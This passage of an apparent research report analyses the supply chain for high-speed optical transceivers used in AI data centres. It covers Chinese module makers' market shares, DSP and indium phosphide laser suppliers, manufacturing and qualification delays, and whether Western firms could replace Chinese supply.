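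Western companies had been merging or leaving the market for some years before that. Finisar, an American firm, was long the largest transceiver maker. II-VI, a maker of optical materials and components, bought it in 2019, then bought the laser company Coherent in 2022 and took the Coherent name. Lumentum, an American laser maker, bought its rival Oclaro in 2018 and soon after sold its data-centre module lines to Cambridge Industries Group of Shanghai. Intel, an early producer of silicon photonics modules, transferred its plug-in module business to the contract manufacturer Jabil in 2023. That year Lumentum returned to modules by buying Cloud Light. Counterpoint Research gives Lumentum about 6% of module revenue in 2025, but Frost & Sullivan gives only 2% to the company that fits Lumentum's description.

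Falling prices made modules an unattractive business for firms with other options. In a presentation on data-centre optics, Wilkinson (2025), an analyst at Cignal AI, forecast that the average price would fall to 50 cents per gigabit by 2027, or $400 for an 800G module. The price falls sharply as volume grows and only moderately as modules get faster. To make money, a company therefore has to start early, before the price drops, and sell very large volumes. American firms could earn higher margins on lasers and other components, and Cignal AI argues that they still do not want to manufacture modules.

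Liu Sheng, who had studied in the United States, founded Innolight in Suzhou in 2008. InnoLight (2023) also lists American venture capitalists among the founders. CapitalG, an investment fund of Google's parent company Alphabet, invested in 2016. A year later Innolight merged with Zhongji Equipment, which began by making washing-machine motors. According to The Wire China, Alphabet no longer owns a stake, though Google remains a major customer.

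Speed seems to have been one of Innolight's main advantages. It announced the first plug-in 800G modules in 2020. According to Zhitongcaijing's summary of its prospectus, Innolight reached mass production of 400G, 800G and 1.6T modules about half a year before its closest competitors. This is the company's own account, but its share of the 800G market supports it. When prices fall quickly, a half-year lead lets the first supplier sell at the highest prices and cut its costs before others enter the market. Chinese makers have also cut delivery times from 12 weeks to eight or fewer, according to The Manila Times.

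Manufacturing yield, the proportion of modules that work, matters for a similar reason. Workers and machines must align tiny optical parts precisely, and a module that fails at the end of the line may waste the expensive chips inside it. More experienced producers waste fewer chips. Counterpoint compares Innolight to Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, and considers Innolight's production skill a larger advantage than cheap labour. Consistent with this, Innolight spent 1.15 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, less than 3% of its revenue.

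Low prices no longer explain much of Chinese firms' position in the market. Cignal AI (2026) finds that component shortages are slowing the usual price declines. China's average export price for optical modules was 23% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, though some of the increase must reflect a shift to faster, more expensive modules. Innolight's gross margin rose from 32% in 2023 to 42% in 2025 and 46% in the first half of 2026. The company attributes the latest increase to selling more high-speed modules. A 46% margin is very high for a business that some American firms left because it was not profitable enough, and it gives them a reason to return.

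Apart from Coherent, the American firms that stayed in modules or returned to them are much smaller than the Chinese leaders. Applied Optoelectronics, a Texas firm that makes its own lasers, had $81 million in revenue from data-centre components in the first quarter of 2026, about 1% of the market and a thirtieth of Innolight's revenue.

### Concentration among buyers

Module makers depend on a few customers. Innolight's five largest customers accounted for more than 75% of its revenue in each year from 2023 to 2025. Five equal customers with a combined share of 75% would contribute 1,125 points to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of its customer base, and unequal shares would contribute more. Cignal AI estimates that American hyperscalers provide over 60% of Innolight's business.

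Nearly all of this business is outside China. The Wire China reports that foreign sales made up 90% of Innolight's revenue in 2025. The share was 94.8% in the first half of 2026. Its sales in mainland China grew 8% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while its sales elsewhere tripled. Counterpoint attributes the imbalance to American export controls on advanced AI chips, which limit Chinese cloud companies to less dense clusters with slower modules. Chinese companies also spend much less. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together made about $9 billion of capital investments in the first quarter of 2026, while Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made $165 billion in the second quarter.

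The United States' share of Innolight's reported revenue fell from 76% in 2023 to 57% in 2025. This probably exaggerates how far the company has diversified, because an American hyperscaler can take delivery in another country, for example where a contractor assembles its servers. Cignal AI's estimate of over 60% is based on the customer's nationality instead.

Because Innolight sells so little in China, its share of the world market understates how much foreign buyers rely on it. China accounts for about a quarter of world spending on transceivers, according to Frost & Sullivan. Combined with Innolight's 2025 revenue, that implies the company has around 9% of the Chinese market and 29% of the market elsewhere, compared with 23% worldwide. The same calculation is not possible for 800G modules alone, but Counterpoint estimates that the leading Chinese makers get over 90% of their 800G and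 1.6T revenue from abroad. Innolight's share of the fastest modules outside China is therefore probably above 39%.

Large buyers can use their size to bring in other suppliers. LightCounting found in August 2026 that shortages were forcing cloud companies to buy from five to seven suppliers instead of the usual two or three, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX* (2026). IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *AOI’s Multi-Year Tier-1 Hyperscaler Deal with Forecasted Demand Exceeding Committed Volumes* describes one hyperscaler's four-year agreement with Applied Optoelectronics for 800G modules and lasers, which starts in December 2026 and includes minimum purchases and requirements for domestic manufacturing. Both indices should fall if other buyers make similar agreements, but only the index by firm should fall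 if they mostly add smaller Chinese suppliers.

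## Who makes the lasers, chips and materials inside the module

The Chinese firms that assemble most transceivers buy their most important chips from American and Japanese companies, which get some of their material from China. Two American companies design most of the DSPs, and American, Japanese and Taiwanese firms make most of the lasers. Laser makers start from indium phosphide wafers, which come mainly from two Japanese firms and an American firm with its factory in Beijing. China refines most of the indium.

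| Layer | Main suppliers and home countries | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished modules, 800G and above | Innolight, Eoptolink (China) | 60% | 2025 |
| DSPs | Marvell, Broadcom (US) | Marvell alone about 70% | Undated |
| Silicon photonics chips | Tower (Israel), GlobalFoundries (US), TSMC (Taiwan) | No reliable estimate | – |
| EMLs | Lumentum, Broadcom (US), Mitsubishi Electric (Japan) | 72% | 2026 |
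| CW lasers | Broadcom, Coherent (US), Sumitomo Electric (Japan), LandMark and LuxNet (Taiwan) | 74% of capacity | 2026 |
| Reactors that grow the laser layers | Aixtron (Germany) | 90% | 2026 |
| InP wafers | Sumitomo Electric, JX Advanced Metals (Japan), AXT (US, factory in China) | 80% | 2026 |
| Refined indium | Producers in China | About 70% | 2024 |

### DSPs and silicon photonics chips

The 70% estimate for Marvell comes from *The Quiet Architect*, in bepresearch's investor newsletter. A newsletter is weak evidence for a market share, but the estimate fits other accounts. *Marvell's Lumentum deal gives optical DSP rivals until 2028* (Liu, 2026) describes Marvell's optical DSP business as dominant.

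Marvell's lead comes partly from being early. According to Marvell (2026), it introduced the first DSP for 1.6T modules with 200-gigabit lanes in 2023 and a more efficient successor, Ara, in 2024. By March 2026 it was shipping Ara in high volume. Broadcom announced a rival DSP that month with 400-gigabit lanes, according to Burke (2026) in *Broadcom’s DSP Launch Intensifies the AI Optics Race with Marvell*. A 1.6T module would need only four lanes at that speed instead of eight. Credo and MaxLinear, two smaller American companies, also sell optical DSPs.

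Marvell's Ara and Broadcom's new chip both use 3-nanometre processes, among the most advanced in production. Both companies design their chips but pay foundries to make them, and they rely mainly on TSMC of Taiwan for their advanced chips. A buyer who switches from Marvell to Broadcom is therefore still exposed to a stoppage at TSMC.

Foundries also make the silicon chips that hold the modulators in a silicon photonics module. Tower, GlobalFoundries and TSMC all offer this service, but there are no reliable figures for their market shares. These chips need much less advanced processes than DSPs do and use the same large wafers as ordinary chips, so new suppliers should find this layer easier to enter than DSPs or lasers.

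### Lasers

The best figures for lasers are TrendForce's from June 2026, reported in Semiconductor Today's *AI data-center expansion to drive monthly capacity of EML and CW-DFB lasers*. Lumentum, Broadcom and Mitsubishi Electric have about 72% of the EML market. Broadcom and Sumitomo Electric lead in CW lasers, followed by Coherent and Taiwan's LandMark and LuxNet, and these five have about 74% of capacity. Across both types, the top three are Broadcom, Lumentum and Sumitomo Electric, with 55%. CW lasers matter more for the newest modules because nearly all 1.6T modules use silicon photonics.

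By contrast, James (2026) claims in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* that Lumentum and Coherent hold most of the world's InP capacity. TrendForce's figures make this very unlikely for data-centre lasers. Coherent is outside the top three, so the two companies could have more than half of the market only if Lumentum alone had over 45%. Broadcom and Sumitomo Electric would then have less than 5% each, even though they lead the market for CW lasers. James's claim could still be true of InP capacity in general, because Lumentum and Coherent also make InP parts for telecoms.

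Lasers are cheap compared with the modules that use them. Frost & Sullivan puts the average 2025 price of a 100-gigabit EML at 58 yuan, or about $8. Eight of them cost around $64, roughly a sixth of the $400 average price of a module.

Marvell, the leading DSP supplier, agreed in November 2026 to buy Lumentum, a leading laser supplier, for $115 billion. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2028 (Uko, 2026, *Marvell to buy Lumentum in $115 billion all-stock deal*), but it still needs approval from regulators in the United States and China. Broadcom already sells both DSPs and lasers, so after the merger two companies would lead in both.

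TrendForce sees a risk for Chinese module makers, according to Semiconductor Today's *Marvell’s acquisition of Lumentum could challenge Broadcom’s market leadership, says TrendForce*. The merged company could withhold lasers from them, sell lasers only with DSPs, or serve Lumentum's own module business first. But it would also have reasons not to do this, since Chinese firms make most of the modules that use Marvell's DSPs. Liu points out that the long wait for the merger to close gives other DSP makers time to win over worried customers.

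### Why silicon cannot supply the light

A semiconductor emits light when an electron drops from a high-energy state into an empty lower-energy one, called a hole. The drop must conserve both energy and momentum, and a particle of light carries almost no momentum. In InP, the lowest-energy free electrons have the same momentum as the holes, so they can drop into the holes and emit light. Physicists call this a direct bandgap, where the bandgap is the energy difference between the two states.

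Silicon can guide, split and modulate light, but it emits light very poorly because it has an indirect bandgap. Its lowest-energy free electrons have a different momentum from its holes, so an electron can emit light only if a crystal vibration makes up the difference at the same moment. This happens so rarely that the electron nearly always loses its energy as heat first.

InP has a bandgap of about 1.34 electronvolts, according to 许 in *“InP短缺将比内存更严峻”！Lumentum、SemiAnalysis警告*. That corresponds to a wavelength of about 925 nanometres, but most links longer than 100 metres use 1,310 or 1,550. To reach those wavelengths, laser makers grow thin layers of related alloys, containing gallium and arsenic, on the InP. The atoms in each layer must line up with those below, or the layers become strained and can crack. InP has the right atomic spacing for these alloys, but silicon's atoms are about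 7% closer together, which makes it very hard to grow good laser layers directly on a silicon wafer.

Gallium arsenide also has a direct bandgap and is the usual material for 850-nanometre lasers. Compound Semiconductor's *AI optics* puts the range of these lasers at up to about 100 metres, which is too short for many links in a large cluster. Silicon photonics modules therefore still need InP lasers, and so do co-packaged optics, which 许 describes as moving the laser without removing it.

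### Why InP lasers are hard to make

The first difficulty is growing the crystal. Dolphin Research (2026), in *磷化铟比稀土还缺？光芯片暗藏“养成系”金贵感*, explains that InP melts at about 1,060°C, and its phosphorus boils off at that temperature unless the furnace holds a pressure of about 27 atmospheres. The pressure stirs the melt and makes the temperature harder to control. A small fluctuation can flip the orientation of the growing crystal, a fault called twinning that usually ruins the ingot. If the crystal cools unevenly, rows of atoms slip out of place, and these defects also form in the layers later grown on top.

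Most wafer makers let the melt freeze slowly from the bottom up. The crystal grows a few millimetres an hour in a sealed furnace, where nobody can see it, and one run often takes several days. If the crystal twins or cracks, the maker loses the whole run. The leading firms design their own furnaces and keep the settings secret, so a newcomer cannot buy the process along with the equipment.

Wider InP crystals are harder to grow because the temperature differs more between centre and edge. Most InP wafers are 3 or 4 inches across, while silicon wafers have long been 12 inches. According to Dolphin Research, fewer than 15% of 6-inch InP crystals are grown successfully. A 6-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 4-inch one, but Compound Semiconductor's *A seismic shift in the supply chain* finds that manufacturers still make 80% of lasers on wafers of 2 to 4 inches. Coherent claims a better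 yield on its 6-inch line than on its 3-inch line, but its figure is the share of working chips from finished wafers, while the 15% figure is for growing the crystals.

The laser is a stack of layers with a total height of 3 to 5 micrometres. A reactor passes hot gases over the wafer, and atoms settle on it one layer at a time. The layers that emit light are a few nanometres thick, and an error of more than one or two atoms in their thickness shifts the wavelength.

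EMLs are even harder to make, because the laser and the modulator on the same chip need different layers. The manufacturer grows one set, etches part of it away, and returns the wafer to the reactor to grow the other set in the gap. In some designs, the two sets are aligned to within tens of nanometres. Powerful CW lasers also need a second growth, to bury the strip that emits the light. Each pass through the reactor spoils some chips, and the losses compound. If three passes each left 80% of the chips intact, only 51% would survive all three.

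Manufacturers then cut the wafer into chips, test them, and run them at high temperature and current. This last step, called burn-in, takes time and test equipment, but it exposes hidden defects that would make chips fail early in use.

Most laser companies do all of this themselves. A laser's performance depends so heavily on how its layers are grown that design and manufacture are hard to separate, and companies guard their recipes. The market is also too small to support a foundry industry like the one for silicon. Dolphin Research cites an estimate by research firm Yole Group that world demand for InP wafers in 2026 is equivalent to about 80,000 twelve-inch silicon wafers, which TSMC can make in about two days.

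Laser companies share an equipment supplier. Aixtron of Germany has about 90% of the market for the reactors they use, which cost around €4 million each.

### Wafers and indium

Dolphin Research puts Sumitomo Electric's share of the InP wafer market at 40%, AXT's at 30% and JX Advanced Metals' at 10%. Not all of Sumitomo's share is available to other companies, because Sumitomo supplies its own laser business first.

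AXT is an American company, but its Chinese subsidiary, Tongmei, makes the wafers in Beijing. The factory's location matters at least as much as its owner's nationality, because China has controlled InP exports since February 2025 (Yang, 2026, *China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain*). An American laser maker that buys from AXT therefore needs the Chinese government's permission for each shipment.

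China's position is strongest in refined indium. The US Geological Survey estimates that China produced about 70% of the world's supply in 2024, with South Korea a distant second. 许 warns that indium is a by-product of zinc smelting, so refiners cannot easily produce more when laser makers need it.

Indium supply is probably not a serious limit, because lasers use so little of the metal. Obtaining it is much easier than growing good crystals. A 2-inch wafer a third of a millimetre thick contains less than 3 grams of indium. Yole Group puts demand in 2026 at up to 3 million wafers of that size, which would contain about 8 tonnes. World production is around 1,000 tonnes a year, most of it for the transparent coatings on screens. Even if wafer makers lost 90% of their indium while growing and sawing the crystals, they would need only about 8% of world output.

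### How far Chinese suppliers have got

Chinese firms have made the most progress with CW lasers. Yuanjie, a laser company from Shaanxi province, says its sales of them grew from around one million in 2024 to around ten million in 2025. At two lasers per 800G module, ten million would supply five million modules, or about an eighth of all modules of 400G and above shipped that year. Its revenue from data-centre lasers rose from 4.6 million yuan in 2023 to 393 million (about $55 million) in 2025, which is better evidence of shipments than a product announcement. In July 2026 it forecast that its first-half profit would be 13 to 14 times that of a year earlier.

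CIC ranks Yuanjie second in the world among sellers of lasers for silicon photonics, but TrendForce does not include it among the leading CW suppliers. CIC counts 2025 revenue from outside customers, which leaves out lasers that companies such as Coherent make for their own modules, while TrendForce counts 2026 production capacity. The leading suppliers TrendForce lists are all American, Japanese or Taiwanese, so by its figures Chinese firms can have at most 26% of CW capacity and 28% of the EML market.

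Chinese firms are a generation behind in EMLs. Dolphin Research reports that they mass-produce 100-gigabit EMLs, which are fast enough for eight-lane 800G modules. It does not expect them to mass-produce the 200-gigabit EMLs that 1.6T modules need until about 2028. By then, Marvell's and Broadcom's customers may be moving to 400-gigabit lanes. Lumentum demonstrated a 400-gigabit EML in March 2026.

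The move to silicon photonics makes this gap less important, because a Chinese module maker can build a 1.6T module with Chinese CW lasers and no EMLs. Lasers for co-packaged optics will be harder because they need much higher power, and Yuanjie is still developing lasers of 300 milliwatts and above.

Other Chinese projects are mostly plans so far. TrendForce reports that Yuanjie intends to spend about 1.25 billion yuan on a plant expansion. Vertilite has announced a roughly $750 million laser factory in Changzhou, and Vital Materials plans to add capacity for 3 million InP wafers a year by 2029. If Vital Materials succeeds, the added capacity would equal total world demand for 2026, but crystal growers often take years to reach good yields.

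Chinese module makers depend on foreign suppliers most for DSPs. 李 reported in August 2026 that DSPs and analogue chips still came mainly from American companies such as Marvell and Broadcom, and TrendForce described the same dependence in November. There is little evidence that any Chinese company ships DSPs for 800G or 1.6T modules in volume. A Chinese designer would need a foundry as advanced as TSMC or have to accept a chip that draws more power.

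### How many firms would have to stop

The table compares the layers by how many firms would have to stop supplying before output of 1.6T modules halved. It assumes that the remaining firms could not expand production, that nobody held inventory, and that each firm's share of 1.6T supply equals its share of the whole layer.

| Layer | Firms | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Module assembly | One or two | Innolight has 39% of modules at 800G and above, and perhaps 50–70% at 1.6T; with Eoptolink, 60% at 800G and above |
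| DSPs | One | Marvell has about 70% |
| CW lasers | Two or three | The four leading suppliers have 74%, so the largest three have at least 55% |
| EMLs | Even all of them would not be enough | Nearly all 1.6T modules use CW lasers |
| InP wafers | Two | Sumitomo Electric and AXT have 70% |

Silicon photonics chips are left out because there are no good figures for foundries' shares. A stoppage at Aixtron would have little immediate effect, since laser makers could keep using the reactors they have, but expanding would be very difficult. If China stopped exporting indium, the remaining 30% of world production would still be several times what wafer makers need, but they would have to outbid other users and find refiners who could make the indium pure enough.

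The numbers for wafers and CW lasers are probably too low, because 1.6T modules are a minority of shipments and many of the same materials go into slower modules. If half the world's InP wafers disappeared, laser and module makers could reserve the rest for their most profitable products, and buyers of 800G and 400G modules would bear most of the shortage.

Module makers would have less room to work around a shortage of DSPs. A chip designed for 100-gigabit lanes cannot handle 200-gigabit ones, so they could not sustain 1.6T production by diverting DSPs from older 800G modules. They would have to redesign their modules around a Broadcom chip, and Broadcom would need enough capacity at TSMC to supply them. If TSMC stopped production, module makers would probably lose both companies' DSPs, but the stoppage would also cut off most of the GPUs that the modules connect.

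## Why buyers cannot quickly switch suppliers

A buyer that switches module suppliers will probably wait one to two years before the new one can deliver in large volumes. The new supplier has to build production lines, learn to run them with few defects and pass the buyer's tests. In 2026 buyers also face a queue, because the main laser makers and many module makers have already sold most of what they can produce.

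### How large the shortage is

Applied Optoelectronics (AOI), the Texas module maker, told investors in August 2026 that demand was 20 to 40% above what it could supply, according to *GPU는 쌓이는데 연결할 게 없어…AI 시대 귀해진 '광통신'* (권, 2026). That would leave 17 to 29% of demand unmet.

Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, told Bloomberg in Tokyo on 9 October that the company's optical components were sold out into early 2029, according to 张 in *Lumentum CEO：公司光学器件售罄至2029年*. 第一财经's *美国光通信龙头Lumentum产能告急 2029年初产能已售罄* (2026) reports the same.

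| Products | Statement | Share of demand unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Lumentum's InP products | July 2026, in James | 30% |
| AOI's modules | August 2026, in 권 | 17–29% |
| Some high-speed modules, all makers | August 2026, unnamed analysts in 권 | Up to 60% |
| Lumentum's scarcest products | October 2026, in 张 | About 70%, into 2027 |
| Other Lumentum products | October 2026, in 张 | 30%, into 2028 |

Other suppliers have made similar statements. In August, Coherent's orders stretched to 2028, according to 东方财富网's *光通信景气爆棚！Coherent季度营收首破20亿美元* (2026). Fabrinet, the contract manufacturer that Nvidia relies on, called demand for transceivers "insatiable" that month and said that customers' forecasts ran beyond 2027. In its early November results, Lumentum again described its capacity as effectively sold out, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026). Innolight has nevertheless kept increasing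 its shipments.

All these companies benefit when investors believe demand is strong. Their order books may also count some demand twice, because a buyer who fears a shortage can place the same order with several suppliers. The size of the shortage is therefore uncertain. Prices are better evidence that the shortage is real, because they usually fall rapidly and are now falling more slowly.

### Three sources of delay

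The time a new supplier needs depends mostly on whether it already has a suitable building and whether it makes its own lasers.

| Step | Approximate time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Adding module assembly lines in an existing building | 6–12 months | Estimate, from AOI's expansion |
| Expanding an existing laser factory | 12–24 months | Coherent's and Lumentum's expansions |
| Building new laser capacity from scratch | 36–60 months | Hurlston |
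| Raising the yield of a new module line | 3–12 months | Estimate |
| Qualification by a large buyer | 6–12 months | Estimate, including about three months of life tests |

These periods overlap. A supplier can send samples from a pilot line while it installs the main one, and improve its yield while the buyer tests the samples. A company with a building and a reliable source of lasers might therefore deliver in volume after 12 to 18 months. If it needs a new laser factory, that will take longer than everything else combined.

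### Building production lines

In August, the module maker AOI planned to raise its capacity from about 200,000 modules a month to 650,000 by the end of the year, with the increase concentrated in 800G and 1.6T. It was already paying for this expansion in the second quarter, when its capital investment was $565.5 million, nearly three times its revenue (Richmond, 2026, *Will Applied Optoelectronics Disappoint With Q3 Earnings Tonight After 18% Intraday Plunge?*).

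AOI's sales forecast implies a slower rise in output. The company expects total revenue of $385 million to $420 million in the fourth quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Optoelectronics (AOI) Returns to GAAP Profit on AI Transceiver Surge* (2026). Its cable-television business brought in $111 million in the third quarter. If that holds steady, about $290 million will come from data centres, or about 240,000 modules a month at $400 each. Full use of the planned capacity would bring in about $780 million a quarter. If new lines open only in December, that would explain some of the gap, but *Applied Optoelectronics Climbs 5% on $2.2 Billion Hyperscaler Supply Deal* (Moadel, 2026) describes the factory expansion as stalled.

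Suppliers also need enough parts to fill new orders. One customer ordered more than $200 million of 1.6T modules from AOI and wanted all of them in the fourth quarter, but AOI could commit to only $70 million to $80 million because it could not get enough components. TrendForce had warned in April that EMLs and CW lasers were in short supply, and that the precise alignment of optical parts made it hard to increase production.

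Laser makers need longer to expand, partly because indium phosphide (InP) is hard to work with. *Coherent Now Sees Growth Above 60% and Its First $4 Billion Quarter* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Coherent doubled its InP capacity in a year and expects to more than double it again by the end of 2027. Expansion is also expensive. Coherent's quarterly capital spending rose from $104 million to $776 million in a year and now equals about a third of its revenue.

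Lumentum has increased capacity at its main factory near Tokyo twelvefold in two years. Its quarterly revenue grew much less, from $481 million to $1,006 million in the year to June 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum’s quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn*. The factory probably started from a low base, or was not yet using much of the new capacity.

Both companies were expanding operations that already had trained staff and working recipes. Hurlston says a company like Lumentum needs three to five years to build new capacity. 第一财经 gives a shorter range of one to three years for expansion projects under way across the optical supply chain, possibly because many of them are for modules and simpler parts.

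### Raising yield

A new production line makes many defective modules until its operators learn to adjust it. If a line starts 100,000 modules a month and 60% of them work, raising that share to 90% increases output from 60,000 working modules to 90,000 with no new equipment.

The line would also waste fewer chips. At a 60% yield, each working module uses 1.7 sets of lasers and DSPs, compared with 1.1 at 90%, unless workers can recover parts from failed modules. When lasers are scarce, moving orders from an experienced manufacturer to a new one can therefore reduce global module production.

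Companies keep their yields secret, so it is hard to know how long the learning takes. AOI's gross margin was about 30% in the second quarter, below Innolight's 46%. Lower yields could explain part of that difference, but so could AOI's smaller scale and its cable-television products. Learning plausibly takes three to twelve months in module assembly, where operators can see the result of an adjustment within days or weeks. Laser makers learn more slowly, because a wafer takes much longer to pass through the factory.

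### Passing qualification

Large buyers test a module thoroughly before they accept it, because one faulty transceiver can slow a training job that uses tens of thousands of GPUs. Procedures differ between buyers but usually include similar tests.

The supplier starts by sending samples. The buyer's engineers measure the brightness and quality of the light, the error rate and the power draw, and repeat the measurements at different temperatures and voltages. They then plug the samples into each model of switch and network card the buyer uses, and connect them to modules from other suppliers. Two modules can both meet the published standard and still work badly together, often because of their firmware. If the firmware is the cause, the supplier has to revise it and the engineers have to repeat the tests.

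Reliability tests take longer and are hard to speed up. Telcordia's GR-468 standard, which the industry has used for decades, calls for lasers and modules to run at high temperature for 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. Other samples go through damp heat, repeated heating and cooling, shock and vibration. If a part fails, the supplier must find the cause, change the design and usually restart the affected test.

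The buyer also inspects the factory, and its approval typically covers a specific design made from specific parts at a specific site. A supplier that changes its laser or moves production to another country may have to repeat some tests, which makes it harder to get around a shortage by swapping components. Finally, the buyer installs a limited number of modules in a working network and monitors them for weeks or months before placing large orders.

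A reasonable estimate for the whole process is six to twelve months when the supplier is new to the buyer. A familiar supplier should need less time for a new product, but it still has to go through the process. AOI signed a supply agreement with an existing hyperscale customer in November and still agreed to spend $2 million to speed up qualification, according to Semiconductor Today's *AOI announces multi-year long-term agreement with tier-1 hyperscale data-center customer*. The money could pay for more engineers and test equipment, but 2,000 hours of testing would still take 12 weeks.

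Suppliers that qualify late may miss much of a module generation. TrendForce considers 2026 and 2027 the crucial years for entering the supply chain for 1.6T modules. According to 鲍's *Lumentum电话会*, Hurlston said on Lumentum's August earnings call that the company had often reached the market with 1.6T before larger competitors and expected to keep the resulting market share throughout the product cycle. A company that starts building a factory for 1.6T modules now could finish as the largest buyers begin moving to 3.2T.

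### How large buyers reserve supply

The biggest buyers secure supply years ahead through long-term agreements to buy a minimum amount. Some also help pay for factories.

| Supplier | Buyer | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | Nvidia | $2 billion equity investment and a nonexclusive supply partnership, March 2026 |
| Lumentum | Nvidia | $2 billion equity investment and a similar partnership, March 2026 |
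| Coherent | Unnamed AI company | About $20 billion over five years for integrated optics, with revenue growing from early 2028 |
| Lumentum | Unnamed customer | More than $5 billion in purchase commitments for optics placed close to the processor or switch chip |
| AOI | Unnamed hyperscaler | At least $1.5 billion of 800G modules in 2027 and $0.7 billion of lasers in 2028–29 |

Nvidia's investments help pay for new capacity, though $2 billion covers only about two and a half quarters of Coherent's current capital spending. The Coherent agreement is nonexclusive, so Coherent can still sell to Nvidia's competitors. Ehsan points out that Nvidia can also move orders between Coherent and Lumentum, which protects it against trouble at either company and keeps them in competition.

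Coherent's $20 billion contract averages $4 billion a year, about two-fifths of its current annual revenue. Coherent will need much of its planned expansion to serve that one customer.

Only some suppliers can get their customers to share the cost of expansion. Hurlston says hyperscalers are willing to put up money for Lumentum's new capacity. AOI's customer committed no capital, and AOI paid for its second-quarter investments largely by selling $539 million of new shares. Lasers are scarcer than modules and fewer companies make them, so laser makers can demand better terms.

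AOI also carries most of the risk that demand will fall short of expectations. AOI and its customer discussed total demand of more than $10 billion over four years, according to 东方财富网's *Applied Optoelectronics与一家一级超大规模数据中心客户签署多年长期协议* (2026), but the customer has committed to only $2.2 billion. At $400 per module, the $1.5 billion for 2027 would buy about 310,000 modules a month, or almost half of AOI's planned capacity.

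### Who is served last

Long-term agreements concentrate the shortage on buyers without them. Suppose supply covers 80% of demand, and buyers with agreements account for 70% of demand. If suppliers fill those orders completely, everyone else gets only a third of what they want.

Smaller cloud companies, universities and national computing projects are probably in this position. They buy too little to interest suppliers in a special agreement, and they rarely have the staff to qualify several modules themselves. AOI, like Innolight, sells mainly to a few large companies. Its ten largest customers provided 99% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

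There is little direct evidence that small buyers are unable to get optical modules. They need few of them. A university cluster of 1,000 GPUs with 2.5 modules per GPU would need 2,500, which AOI could make in about nine hours at its August capacity. Many small buyers also get their modules as part of a complete system from Nvidia, Cisco or a server maker, and benefit from that company's place in the queue. Small buyers may pay more and wait longer, but a mid-sized cloud company that wants tens of thousands of GPUs and buys its own modules is probably worse off.

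### Whether Western makers could replace the Chinese firms

In Counterpoint Research's *Hidden China risks are emerging in America’s multibillion-dollar AI data center boom* (2026), the firm's analyst Neil Shah argues that Western companies such as Coherent and Lumentum have advanced designs but lack the cleanrooms, automated packaging and yield to absorb Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months. He gives no calculation, but published market shares and growth rates allow a rough test.

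The American firms in Frost & Sullivan's ranking had 9% of the market for 800G and above in 2025. They would have to grow to 7.6 times their size to take over Innolight's and Eoptolink's 60%. All suppliers not known to be Chinese, including the American firms, would have to grow to 3.2 times their combined size.

How quickly buyers can switch depends on how fast other suppliers can expand. Innolight's revenue grew 2.9-fold in the year to the first quarter of 2026, a good indication of how fast an experienced manufacturer can grow with strong demand and good access to parts. Coherent's sales of fast modules took two years to grow 2.5-fold.

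| Suppliers that expand | Growth needed | Time at Innolight's pace | Time at Coherent's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked American firms | 7.6-fold | 23 months | 53 months |
| All suppliers not known to be Chinese | 3.2-fold | 13 months | 31 months |

These times are optimistic because they assume that demand will not grow. Replacement suppliers would also have to meet new demand, and TrendForce expects shipments of more than 92 million modules in 2026, up from 26.5 million in 2023.

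Other suppliers' announced expansions are much too small to replace Innolight and Eoptolink. The two companies had 48% of the market Cignal AI measured in the first quarter. If they have the same share of TrendForce's 92 million modules, they would ship about 3.7 million a month. AOI plans to add 450,000 a month, or 12% of that. Coherent expects its quarterly revenue to reach $4 billion for the first time in the fiscal year ending in June 2028, 69% above its latest quarter, but customers have already reserved much of the increase.

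Replacement would be easier in some ways than these plans suggest. If Innolight and Eoptolink lost their American customers, they would stop buying many of the American and Japanese lasers and DSPs they now use. Western module makers could buy those parts instead, without waiting three to five years for new laser factories. The main limits would then be assembly, yield and qualification, where companies can progress faster. Contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet could take on part of the work. Some firms have also grown quickly from a small base, such as AOI, whose data-centre revenue rose from $44 million to $156 million in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

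Counterpoint is therefore almost certainly right that buyers could not fully replace Chinese modules within 12 months, and probably right that they could not do so within 24. Full replacement seems more likely to take two to four years, far less than the decade some in the industry say they would need to comply with a ban. Fabrinet's chief executive, Seamus Grady, has said that restrictions on Chinese modules could be an opportunity for the company, but that cutting off supply all at once could disrupt the whole industry. His warning deserves some weight because Fabrinet would gain business from a ban.

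Partial replacement is much easier. A buyer that gets 60% of its modules from Chinese firms and wants to reduce that to 50% needs to replace only a sixth of its Chinese supply. One new supplier might provide that volume within 18 months, but the buyer's competitors are trying to sign up the same suppliers.

### Whether the shortage will last

Shortages of optical parts have turned into gluts before. In 2000, telecoms companies ordered more components than the industry could make, and suppliers expanded rapidly. Orders collapsed the next year. JDS Uniphase, then the largest supplier and the company Lumentum later split from, lost more than $50 billion in its 2001 fiscal year, mostly because it wrote down the value of companies it had bought during the boom.

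Smaller reversals have happened since. AOI's revenue halved between 2017 and 2019 after large data-centre customers cut their orders. Lumentum's revenue fell by almost a quarter in its 2024 fiscal year, as customers used up stocks they had built during the pandemic shortages.

The same thing could happen again. Cloud companies now spread their orders over more suppliers, which makes duplicate orders more likely, and they can cancel anything beyond their minimum commitments when supply improves. Many of the new factories will open between 2027 and 2029. 第一财经 reported in September that the expansion was intensifying competition, with volumes rising and prices falling, and that factories that miss the next module generation could become a financial burden. A glut would hurt suppliers but make switching much easier, because buyers could choose among companies with spare capacity and qualification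 would be the main delay.

So far, supply shows signs of easing only for slower modules. AOI expected to lose $20 million to $25 million in 100G module sales in the third quarter because of a shortage of memory for switches. The modules were available, but customers had fewer switches to plug them into. A similar shortage of switches or GPUs could reduce demand for 800G modules.

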